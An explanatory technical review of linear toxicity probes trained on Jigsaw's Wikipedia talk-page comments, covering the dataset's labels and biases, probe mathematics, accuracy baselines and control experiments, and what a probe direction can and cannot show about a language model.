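# Linear toxicity probes trained on the Jigsaw comment data: what a probe direction does and does not establish

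## The comments, the language model and the probe

A linear toxicity probe is a simple classifier that estimates whether a text is toxic from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. Researchers train the probe on comments that people have labelled and leave the language model unchanged. The trained probe amounts to one list of weights, which researchers also treat as the model's "toxicity direction". They look up which words it is most strongly associated with, subtract it during generation to make the output less toxic, and use it to describe how fine-tuning changed a model.

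Linear probes began as a tool for explaining neural networks. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) traces the method to work by Alain in 2016 and describes how others later used it to steer models, first for truthfulness and then for toxicity. The usual starting point for toxicity is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They were studying how direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a model less toxic. DPO is a kind of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) used much the same method on four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

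### The Jigsaw comments

All of these probes are trained on the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a dataset that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released in 2017 for a competition on the machine-learning site Kaggle. The comments come from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss and argue about changes to articles. The labelling builds on a method that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described in *Ex Machina*. They collected crowd workers' judgements of personal attacks in more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments, then used a classifier to label another 63 million. According to Rob (2017), who worked at the crowdsourcing firm CrowdFlower, Jigsaw recruited a few thousand contributors through the firm to mark which kind of toxicity, if any, each comment in the Kaggle data showed.

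A majority vote turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, a 1 means that most annotators assigned the attribute to the comment. A comment that a bare majority of raters found toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all of its raters found toxic, and the labels provide no information for a probe to distinguish the two.

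It is less clear what the raters understood by "toxic". For details, TensorFlow's entry refers readers to *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public release of toxicity ratings. In that release's description, raters choose between calling a contribution toxic and calling it healthy. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) defines toxic language as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" wording that is likely to make someone leave a conversation. The Kaggle raters may have used a similar definition, but one published in 2022 is not evidence of what their instructions contained. Both descriptions were written about conduct in a conversation, not about the language model output that researchers later use the probe to make less toxic.

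The dataset uses six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate (called "identity attack" in some copies). A comment can have several labels or none. Of the 159,571 comments in the training set, 15,294, or just under one in ten, are labeled toxic. Cho and colleagues also count 8,449 obscene comments, 7,877 insults, 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. Another 5,707 comments are labeled toxic but have none of those four more specific labels. The dataset therefore doesn't specify what makes more than a third of the toxic comments toxic, and threats make up at most about 3 percent of them. A probe trained to make a single yes-or-no distinction on this data will be shaped mainly by the most common kinds of toxic comment.

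Raters could mark a comment obscene or insulting without a majority calling it toxic, so a comment that lacks the toxic label may still have one of the others. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) therefore samples its non-toxic comments only from those with all six labels at zero. It is more common to use all 144,277 comments that lack the toxic label, whatever other labels they have.

In *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had master's students re-annotate 1,983 of the comments, deliberately leaving out the severe cases. The new labels broadly agreed with Jigsaw's, even though the study used a narrower definition (an insult, or an incitement to hate or violence). The students' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pachinger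 and colleagues cite 0.45 for the annotation by Wulczyn's team. They also examined 60 comments on which five annotators had split three to two, and found that in 41 of them it was unclear whether the remark was an insult at all.

Other labels look like plain mistakes. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) lists a misspelled "f*ck you" addressed to everyone and the line "Keep crying, hater" among the training comments marked non-toxic. The labels also have systematic biases, notably towards calling any comment with a swear word toxic, according to the data card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

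This dataset is easily confused with Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also released through Kaggle with nearly the same label names. Civil Comments is later and much larger. According to its TensorFlow entry, its text comes from the comment sections of about 50 news sites between 2015 and 2017. The competition version on Hugging Face has 1,804,874 training comments, with scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no labels, so anyone training a two-class probe on it must first choose a cut-off. A "Jigsaw probe" could mean a probe trained on either dataset, and the two would have learned from comments by different people on different subjects.

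Lee and colleagues give the size of the Wikipedia set as 561,808 comments, and Yang and colleagues repeat the figure, but it matches neither dataset. TensorFlow's entry and the Hugging Face card both list 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, 223,549 in all, excluding the test comments that Kaggle did not use for scoring. The larger figure remains unexplained, even in the README of *dpo toxic*, the code repository that Lee and colleagues released. The discrepancy probably matters little for the results. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used the same method with 15,294 toxic and 144,277 non-toxic comments and reached 94.31 percent accuracy on the held-out tenth, where Lee and colleagues had reported 94 percent. But a reader who wants to reproduce the original probe exactly cannot be sure which comments Lee and colleagues used.

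### From the residual stream to a direction

A language model of the transformer type first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In GPT-2 medium d is 1,024. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, leaving out some normalisation steps,

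x^(ℓ+1) = x^ℓ + Att^ℓ(x^ℓ) + MLP^ℓ(x^ℓ + Att^ℓ(x^ℓ)),

where x^ℓ is the token's vector on entering layer ℓ. This running sum is the residual stream. Because everything in it arrives by addition, it makes sense to ask how much a given layer, or a single neuron, pushed the sum one way or another.

After the last layer, the model uses a final matrix, the unembedding, to score every possible next token. The matrix has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the last residual-stream vector is that token's score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token becomes more likely when the residual stream points more closely in the direction of its row.

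The probe reads the same vector for a different purpose. In the recipe of Lee and colleagues, the model processes a whole comment, and the researchers take the last-layer residual stream at every token and average it into a single vector x. The probe then computes

P(toxic | x) = σ(w·x + b),

where w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum w·x + b of zero gives a probability of one half. A sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

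Lee and colleagues, and later *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), use a softmax where Yang and colleagues use σ. With two classes the formulas agree. If the classifier has one weight vector w₁ for toxic and another w₀ for non-toxic, the softmax probability of "toxic" equals σ((w₁ − w₀)·x), apart from the constant term. Anything w₁ and w₀ have in common cancels out. In such a probe, the vector that matches w in the formula above is therefore w₁ − w₀, and w₁ alone may point in a different direction.

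The formula also shows why people speak of a probe direction. The points where the probe gives a probability of 0.5, so that w·x + b = 0, form a flat boundary through the d-dimensional space, and w is at right angles to it. If x moves a distance α along w, the sum inside σ rises by α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If x moves at right angles to w, the probability does not change. The probe therefore responds only to position along one line in the 1,024-dimensional space. Features of a comment such as its topic or grammar affect the probability only by shifting x along that line.

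Because w·x is linear, the dot product of w with the vector averaged over tokens equals the average of its dot products with the single-token vectors. This gives researchers some justification for applying w one token at a time, which they must do if they want to intervene while a model is generating text. It does not guarantee that w separates single tokens well, because the probe was trained only to separate whole comments.

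Because w has as many entries as the residual stream, researchers can treat it like one of the model's own vectors. They can multiply it by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits it would raise, compare it with a neuron's output weights, or subtract it from the stream. Being able to do these calculations doesn't show that the model uses the direction, because the probe was fitted separately, to labels the model did not need for predicting the next token.

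### Prompts that draw out toxic text, and the tools that score it

Testing how the direction affects a model's output requires text for the model to continue. Most tests use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, particularly its "challenge" subset. The 1,199 prompts in this subset tend to draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. Cho and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens after each prompt. An automatic classifier then gives each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the main reported result is the average over all the prompts.

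Lee and colleagues, like Cho and colleagues, used Perspective API for the scoring. Jigsaw built this online service with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and will keep the service running only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old outputs or to score new methods on the same scale as the published ones.

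Yang and colleagues instead used Detoxify, a BERT language model that the company Unitary fine-tuned to classify toxic text. Anyone can download it, so its scores will stay reproducible. However, Unitary trained it on Jigsaw's competition data, including the Wikipedia comments, so it shares training data with the probes it helps evaluate. Scores from Perspective and Detoxify are not interchangeable. For GPT-2 medium on the challenge prompts, with no intervention, Lee and colleagues report an average of 0.453 from Perspective, while Yang and colleagues report 0.545 from Detoxify. Differences in how the teams generated the text may account for part of that gap. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, and *One Vector or Many?* adds a further safeguard by using four different classifiers.

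### Four claims about a probe direction

A paper that calls w "the toxicity direction" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

1. The label is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The test is accuracy on labelled comments that the probe did not see in training, set against what a trivial classifier would score.

2. The direction tracks toxicity, and not something that merely accompanies it in the Wikipedia comments, such as swearing. This takes comments in which the two come apart, for instance a polite-sounding threat and a friendly remark full of profanity.

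3. Pushing along the direction changes what the model writes, which is what researchers mean by steering. Here the test is to generate text from the same prompts with and without a multiple of w added or subtracted, and to check that an equally large push in a random direction does not do the same.

4. The model itself relies on the direction when it produces toxic text. To find out, researchers have to remove or alter the activations' component along w, leave the rest alone, and see whether the toxic text goes away. Success at steering does not settle this. In *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), amplifying certain vectors inside the model's MLP layers made its output more toxic, yet suppressing those same vectors had little effect.

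## Training the probe and judging its accuracy

Most papers support the first claim, decodability, with a single accuracy figure, such as the 94 percent that Lee and colleagues report for GPT-2 medium. How strongly this figure supports the claim depends on how they trained the probe and how well a much simpler classifier would do on the same comments.

### Choices in the recipe

Lee and colleagues use the last layer, which is convenient because its output goes almost straight into the unembedding, but a probe may work better at another layer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning invented content in a model's answer, and found that AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower at the final layer than at a selected earlier one. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Analysing Self-Harm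 Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer and reported the best. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the safe procedure is to choose the layer on one set of comments and report the score on another. *Aligned Probing* presents its results on toxicity as an alternative to earlier findings, including those of Lee and colleagues, that place toxicity in the upper layers.

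The main alternative to averaging over all of a comment's tokens is to use only the last token, whose vector can include information from all earlier tokens through attention. An average reflects an insult anywhere in the comment, but less strongly when the comment is long. Results on related tasks are mixed. In *Grounding Probes*, averaging beat a single token in all 28 combinations of layer and model, by at least 0.07 AUROC. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the last token worked better for a harmfulness direction in three models, with scores on Llama-8B of 86.3 for the last token and 84.1 for the average. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found the two about equal in early layers, with the last token generally better in deeper ones. None of these experiments used toxic comments, so they don't establish which method is better for the Jigsaw data.

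Averaging also makes it easy for the probe to work like a word list. Since a comment's score is in effect the average of its tokens' scores, a direction that gave high scores to swear words and low scores to all other words would separate many of the toxic comments from the non-toxic ones.

Training usually means finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a comment with label y (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and predicted probability p, the loss is

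−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a toxic comment, the loss is 0.13 if the probe predicts 0.88 and 2.12 if it predicts 0.12. Each training step moves w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x, summed over comments. Toxic comments that the probe underrates move w towards their activations, and non-toxic comments that it overrates move w away from theirs. Comments that it already classifies confidently and correctly have almost no effect. Hard cases and labelling mistakes therefore have a large influence on w, whereas the difference of means, a common alternative to w, gives every comment in a class equal weight.

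Researchers often add a penalty on the length of w, known as L2 regularisation or, in a closely related form, weight decay. It discourages the probe from overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. In *Grounding Probes*, probes trained on the full activations with 15,090 examples reached a training AUROC of up to 0.9995 but only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. The Jigsaw probe on GPT-2 medium is at less risk of overfitting because it has 1,024 weights and (on the usual count) about 143,600 training comments. But the penalty can also change the direction of w, so two probes with the same accuracy may point in different directions.

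The probes' training settings are poorly documented. Cho and colleagues report using 20 passes through the data, batches of 128 comments, a learning rate of 0.0005 and weight decay of 0.01. Lee and colleagues say the probe's settings are in an appendix, but its tables cover only DPO and the method they used to generate toxic text. Yang and colleagues list settings for DPO but none for the probe.

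All three teams train on 90 percent of the comments and hold out the other 10 percent. Yang and colleagues call the held-out comments a test set in one place and a validation set in another. If they used these comments to make choices, such as when to stop training, the reported accuracy would be slightly too high.

A random split also takes the held-out comments from the same website and labelling project as the training comments, so the score is weak evidence of how well the probe works on other text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and got over 98 percent accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the same kind of probe recognised at most 43 percent, and in one case none.

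### What 94 percent accuracy amounts to

About 9.6 percent of the Jigsaw comments are labeled toxic, so a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic is right about 90.4 percent of the time.

The table compares the published accuracies with that baseline. It assumes that the held-out tenth contains 15,957 comments, 1,529 of them toxic, as it would with the usual dataset of 159,571. Of the three teams, only Cho and colleagues report the class counts. The other two also quote the unexplained larger dataset size, so the last two columns are estimates for their probes.

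| Model | Source | Accuracy | Errors in 15,957 comments | Reduction in errors against always "non-toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "non-toxic") | – | 90.4% | 1,529 | – |
| GPT-2 medium | Lee and colleagues | 94% | 957 | 37% |
| GPT-2 medium | Yang and colleagues | 95.6% | 702 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 92.6% | 1,181 | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yang and colleagues | 96.1% | 622 | 59% |
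| Mistral-7B | Yang and colleagues | 91.0% | 1,436 | 6% |
| GPT-2 Large | Cho and colleagues | 91% | 1,436 | 6% |

The two probes with 91 percent accuracy are barely better than no probe by this measure. They may still rank toxic comments well above non-toxic ones, but accuracy alone is weak evidence of that.

Two teams trained probes on GPT-2 medium in nearly the same way and got accuracies of 94 and 95.6 percent. Random variation in which tenth of the comments is held out would shift such a figure by only about 0.4 points in either direction, so the gap probably comes from differences in training or data. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do worse, though these models are about twenty times as large as GPT-2 medium. The larger models' activations are unlikely to hold less information about toxicity. The training settings probably suited some models' activations better than others, and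 if so, these accuracies are a poor way to rank models.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed toxic comments from false alarms. At 94 percent accuracy, the probe's 957 errors could be 700 misses and 257 false alarms. It would then have caught 829 of the 1,529 toxic comments, a recall of 54 percent. Of the 1,086 comments it flagged, 829 would be toxic, a precision of 76 percent. With 257 misses and 700 false alarms, accuracy would be the same, but recall would be 83 percent and precision 65 percent.

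AUROC is a better main measure than accuracy here. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* uses it because it doesn't depend on the threshold and is robust to class balance. AUROC also depends only on w, the one part of the probe that researchers go on to read or subtract as a direction. Changing b shifts every comment's score by the same amount, which can change the accuracy a great deal but leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

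AUROC can make a classifier for a rare class look better than it is in use. Suppose a probe catches 80 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, its precision would be 94 percent. In the Jigsaw test set it would be 63 percent, because 5 percent of the 14,428 non-toxic comments is 721 false alarms. A paper should therefore report precision and recall alongside AUROC, and give the proportion of toxic comments.

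A lower accuracy can be more informative when the baseline is also lower. Cho and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish four categories of toxicity (insult, identity hate, obscene and threat) and reached 76 percent accuracy, or 75 percent with an added term that pushed the probe vectors apart. The most common category, obscene, accounts for only about 46 percent of the category labels. The exact baseline is uncertain because one comment can have several labels, but the category probes seem to improve on it by far more than the 0.6 points that their two-class probe gains over always giving the same answer.

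### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe may also beat the constant answer for reasons that have little to do with what the language model has learned. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe under conditions where it should fail, or by testing a simpler classifier on the same task.

The simplest check is to shuffle the training labels at random and train again. The new probe should have an AUROC near 0.5 on held-out comments with their real labels. If it does much better, something is wrong with the experiment. Accuracy would be misleading here too, because a probe trained on shuffled Jigsaw labels can score about 90 percent by answering "non-toxic" every time.

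Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder check for probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have got most of its score on the real task by memorising words.

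This is a good argument for linear probes, though their 71.2 percent accuracy on random tags shows that they also memorise a lot. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The word's identity seems to have been easier to read from the first layer.

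*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks don't look like real language. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model is "a pure memorizer". Comparing results on the two tasks can still measure how easily a probe memorises, but the control task isn't a neutral version of the original.

A later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), measures selectivity as the AUROC on true labels minus the AUROC on shuffled labels. It shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe that detects only position scores no better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

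Both ideas could apply to toxicity probes. Researchers could randomly choose ordinary words that are about as common as swear words, and label a comment 1 if it contains any of them. If a probe learned this task about as well as it learned toxicity, its Jigsaw score would be weak evidence of anything beyond word recognition. Researchers could also shuffle the toxicity labels separately among comments with swear words and comments without them, to find out how much the probe detects beyond swearing.

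High selectivity can rule out memorisation of arbitrary labels, but it doesn't establish that a probe tracks toxicity, because a probe that responds only to swearing could also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for toxicity.

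### Comparing the probe with word counts

Training a classifier on the words alone is the most direct way to find out how much they contribute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a standard version for detecting unsafe prompts. This version turns each text into a list of word counts, gives rarer words more weight (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the lists. It is the same kind of classifier as the probe, but its inputs are word counts instead of activations. It is called a bag-of-words model because it ignores word order, although versions that count pairs of adjacent words are also common.

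A word-count baseline can be hard to beat. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) ran several controls on a task with ten emotions, where guessing gives 10 percent. A probe with shuffled labels scored 10.6 percent, word counts 54.6 and the best probe 63.6. Word counts therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the best probe's lead over guessing. A probe on the model's initial token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5 percent, almost the same as word counts. The best probe's nine-point lead over these two baselines is a better estimate of what the model's processing added than its full lead over guessing.

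Toxicity seems to be especially easy to detect from word counts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUROC of 0.903 on a toxicity task, while a method using the activations of two language models reached 0.952 and 0.926. The gap was much wider on sentiment, 0.83 against 0.97, because phrases such as "not bad" mean something that the separate words do not. The comparison is imperfect, since the activation method had no labels for the models it was tested on, but it gives an idea of how accurate a classifier can be using vocabulary alone. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, for harmful prompts, a simple classifier based on words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95, while probes scored above 98.

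None of the three teams in the table reports a word-count baseline for its Jigsaw probe. The dataset is biased towards labelling any comment with a swear word as toxic, so such a baseline would probably score high.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison a rule, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both the majority class and a classifier given only the text. The rule is too strict as a definition of decodability, because a label can be decodable from both the text and the activations. Everything in the activations was computed from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could always match the probe. But the rule is sensible for claiming that the model has computed something about toxicity beyond which words the comment contains.

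### Probing a model that has barely trained

Another control removes what the language model has learned. Researchers run the comments through a copy of the model with its initial random weights and train the same kind of probe on those activations.

A probe on an untrained network can score above chance because random weights still give different tokens different vectors. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03. If a comment's average vector contains the random vector for "idiot", a probe can detect it by pointing w along that vector, with only a little interference from the other words. An untrained network can therefore preserve a rough count of each word that a linear probe can read.

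Maruyama and Pace came across this effect while studying Olmo 3 7B, a language model whose checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. They used 39 checkpoints, from the start of training to the finished chat model. At each one, they collected activations on harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and on harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, in seven categories such as violence and privacy violation. They computed the probe direction at each checkpoint as a difference of means at layer 15, the layer that had worked best in the finished model.

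Maruyama and Pace found that AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near initialisation, before the model could have learned anything about harm. They suspected that a small set of words separated the two groups of prompts, and that the probe could detect these words from token identity alone. To test this, they had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. For some categories, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed close to 1, even at initialisation, so the paraphrasing had not removed every shortcut.

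They then used test data from Wang and colleagues in which the harmless prompts were harmful ones with only the dangerous content replaced, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about bread. With sentence structure matched, the untrained model now scored somewhat near chance (Maruyama and Pace reported about 0.5 to 0.7 in an earlier draft), and scores rose over training roughly as expected. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, the high early scores returned, which suggests that the probe could exploit sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

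The Jigsaw data should offer fewer shortcuts of this kind, because its toxic and non-toxic comments all come from Wikipedia talk pages. Maruyama and Pace took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, which differ in style as well as in harmfulness. But a probe trained on Jigsaw could still rely on vocabulary, and training the same probe on an untrained GPT-2 medium would show how much of the 94 percent accuracy vocabulary could account for. The finding in *Aligned Probing* that toxicity representations emerge early in pre-training needs the same control, because a high early score is evidence of learning only if it exceeds the score at step zero.

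### What a high score leaves open

If a probe clearly beats a constant prediction on held-out comments, the Jigsaw label is linearly decodable from the model's activations. If it also beats classifiers trained on word counts and on an untrained model's activations, the model's training has made something about the label easier to decode than it was from the words themselves. Neither result identifies the feature the probe responds to, which could still be a correlate of toxicity in Wikipedia comments.

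Decodability also does not show that the model uses the information. In the Olmo results, a harmfulness direction separated the prompts almost perfectly even in a network with random weights, which has no learned behaviour for the direction to control. Maruyama and Pace also added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished chat model, to see whether they changed how often it refused requests. The earliest directions mostly made the output incoherent, and after rescaling they still did not control refusals reliably. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had modest, predictable effects. The early failures are not conclusive, because training had reorganised the activation space and a direction from step zero might not mean anything in the finished model. Still, AUROC was high at both the start and end of training, so it did not predict which directions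 would work.

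## Finding out what the probe responds to

A probe learns whatever separates the comments that raters called toxic from the others. The toxic comments also contain more swearing, mention some groups of people more often and tend to be shorter, so the probe direction w may reflect any of these differences.

### Bias in the labels

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. It gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of their test set was toxic. If the training set had the same proportion, roughly 58 percent of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a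 classifier that took the word as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than not. The same calculation gives 38 percent for "homosexual", 19 percent for "muslim" and 12 percent for "white". Their dataset is almost the same size as the Kaggle training set and comes from the same talk pages, so a Jigsaw probe probably faces a similar skew.

Raters can also add bias. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary. In two Twitter datasets, the more a tweet's wording resembled the dialect, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35). A classifier trained on the first dataset flagged 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in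 white-aligned English. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures can't be assumed to hold for Wikipedia comments, where the dialect is probably rarer, but they show that a label can depend on what raters know about the writer.

The two biases need different remedies. Adding neutral comments about gay people would correct the first, but adding tweets labelled by the same raters in the same way would only repeat the second. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists sampling, raters' attitudes and the make-up of the online commenting population as possible causes of identity bias.

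Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later found the identity problem in Detoxify, a classifier trained on the Kaggle comments themselves. In *NLPGuard*, they estimated how much each word contributed to Detoxify's toxic predictions and took the 400 words with the highest scores. One expert judged that 66 of these words referred to protected attributes such as race, religion or sexual orientation, another counted 72, and ChatGPT counted 93. Some of the words may be slurs, which a toxicity classifier has good reason to use. But Detoxify had relied on words it didn't need. When Greco and colleagues removed every training comment containing a word ChatGPT had picked out and retrained the model, only 37 of its top 400 words referred to protected attributes, and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.816. Yang and colleagues used Detoxify to score their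 steered outputs, so a probe and its evaluator could share this bias and agree because of it.

### Why a probe uses more than it needs

Even when a model's activations contain a clean feature for toxicity, a trained probe can also rely on other features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even under conditions chosen to favour the probe.

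They split the activation vector into z_p, the features that change when the concept itself changes, and z_m, all the others, and argue that under certain assumptions the trained probe always gives z_m some weight. They assume that z_p and z_m occupy separate coordinates, that z_p alone can separate the two classes perfectly with a flat boundary, and that z_m also separates the classes among the examples closest to that boundary. They also assume that the language model stays fixed, the activations are centred on zero, and training looks for the maximum-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between itself and the nearest examples.

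For example, suppose one coordinate measures toxicity and a second measures swearing, and the comments nearest the boundary are a toxic one at (1, 0.5) and a non-toxic one at (−1, −0.5). A probe that uses only the first coordinate leaves a gap of 1 on each side. If w tilts to point along (1, 0.5), the gap grows to √1.25, or about 1.12. Training therefore selects the tilted probe, which gives swearing half as much weight as toxicity, even though toxicity alone would classify every comment correctly. A politely worded threat at (3, −1) doesn't change this, because it is far enough from the boundary to stay on the right side.

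The Jigsaw data doesn't meet these assumptions exactly. None of the published probes separates the classes perfectly, and logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution only when the classes are separable and training runs for long enough. Dropping perfect separability makes the problem worse, though, because swearing then also helps the probe correct errors. More seriously, the proof shows only that the weight on z_m isn't zero, which is true both of a probe that gives swearing very little weight and of one that detects little else. Kumar and colleagues also ran their experiments on other tasks, such as sentiment and natural language inference. How much w depends on correlates of toxicity therefore still has to be measured.

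### Reading the direction as a list of tokens

Researchers most often inspect w with the logit lens, multiplying w by the unembedding matrix and sorting the tokens by the result. Adding w to the last-layer residual stream would raise the logits of the top-ranked tokens the most.

Yang and colleagues listed the top five or six tokens for each of their four probes and concluded that the probes mostly map to toxic tokens. This holds for three of the models. Mistral's six tokens are all swear words or pieces of them, GPT-2 medium's are all swear words except "holes", and Gemma's are all swear words except "rungsseite", a German fragment. Llama's list is more mixed, with two spellings of one swear word and "dirty" alongside "en", "kommen" and "iyah".

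Longer lists of the tokens closest to w are less uniformly toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Olmo-1B, one on ordinary web text and one on data that included a quarter posts from the forum 4chan. They trained Jigsaw probes on each layer of both models, chose the most accurate layer and looked up the 50 tokens closest to w. About 6 were toxic for the first model and 11 for the second, so about four fifths of the second model's tokens still weren't toxic. Li and colleagues take the difference between the models as evidence that toxic training data helps a model understand toxicity better.

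Even a list made up entirely of swear words would not establish what the probe detects. At the last layer, each token's vector already encodes the model's predictions for the next token, so w may be picking out comments in which the model repeatedly gives swear words a high probability. That would happen whether the probe tracked toxicity or only swearing. The list also cannot represent kinds of toxicity that have no typical word, such as the threat "I know where your children go to school", in which every token is harmless on its own.

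A few top tokens also describe little of w. If a token's unembedding row has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with w, it accounts for only 9 percent of w's squared length. The ranking also depends on whether it uses dot products, which favour tokens with long rows, or cosines, which don't. So the fragments in Llama's list don't prove that its probe is bad, and subtracting the probe's direction did make the model's output less toxic.

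Looking at which inputs trigger a probe gives more direct evidence of what it responds to. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) ranked words by how strongly they triggered probes for various kinds of harm. Many of the top words were relevant, but they also included "say", "top" and "stopped".

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a toxicity probe's score back through Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximation built from sparse features, each of which is active on only a few kinds of text, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the score. A small set of features explained a substantial part of the score, and two features in the first layer accounted for most of that part. One responds to insults about intelligence or sanity and was active in about half of the prompts. The other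 responds to strong expletives and slurs. The study used paired texts meant to isolate toxicity from keywords, rather than the Jigsaw comments, and the probe's score still depended largely on vocabulary.

### Separate directions for insults, threats and hate

If w mostly reflects the most common kind of toxic comment, a separate vector for each kind should behave differently. Cho and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large with vectors for the insult, identity hate, obscene and threat labels, and a fifth vector trained on toxic comments with none of those labels.

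The insult and obscene vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.76, which makes them nearly interchangeable. Obscene and threat had only 0.18, and the average over all ten pairs was about 0.36. Even 0.18 is well above the level expected of random vectors, so the categories share something, but the obscene vector accounts for only about 3 percent of the threat vector's squared length. Part of this separation may come from the training task, because training a classifier to tell threats from obscenities can push their vectors apart, whatever the model's own representation looks like. Cho and colleagues then added a penalty on similarity, which brought obscene and threat down to 0.01 but insult and obscene only to 0.71.

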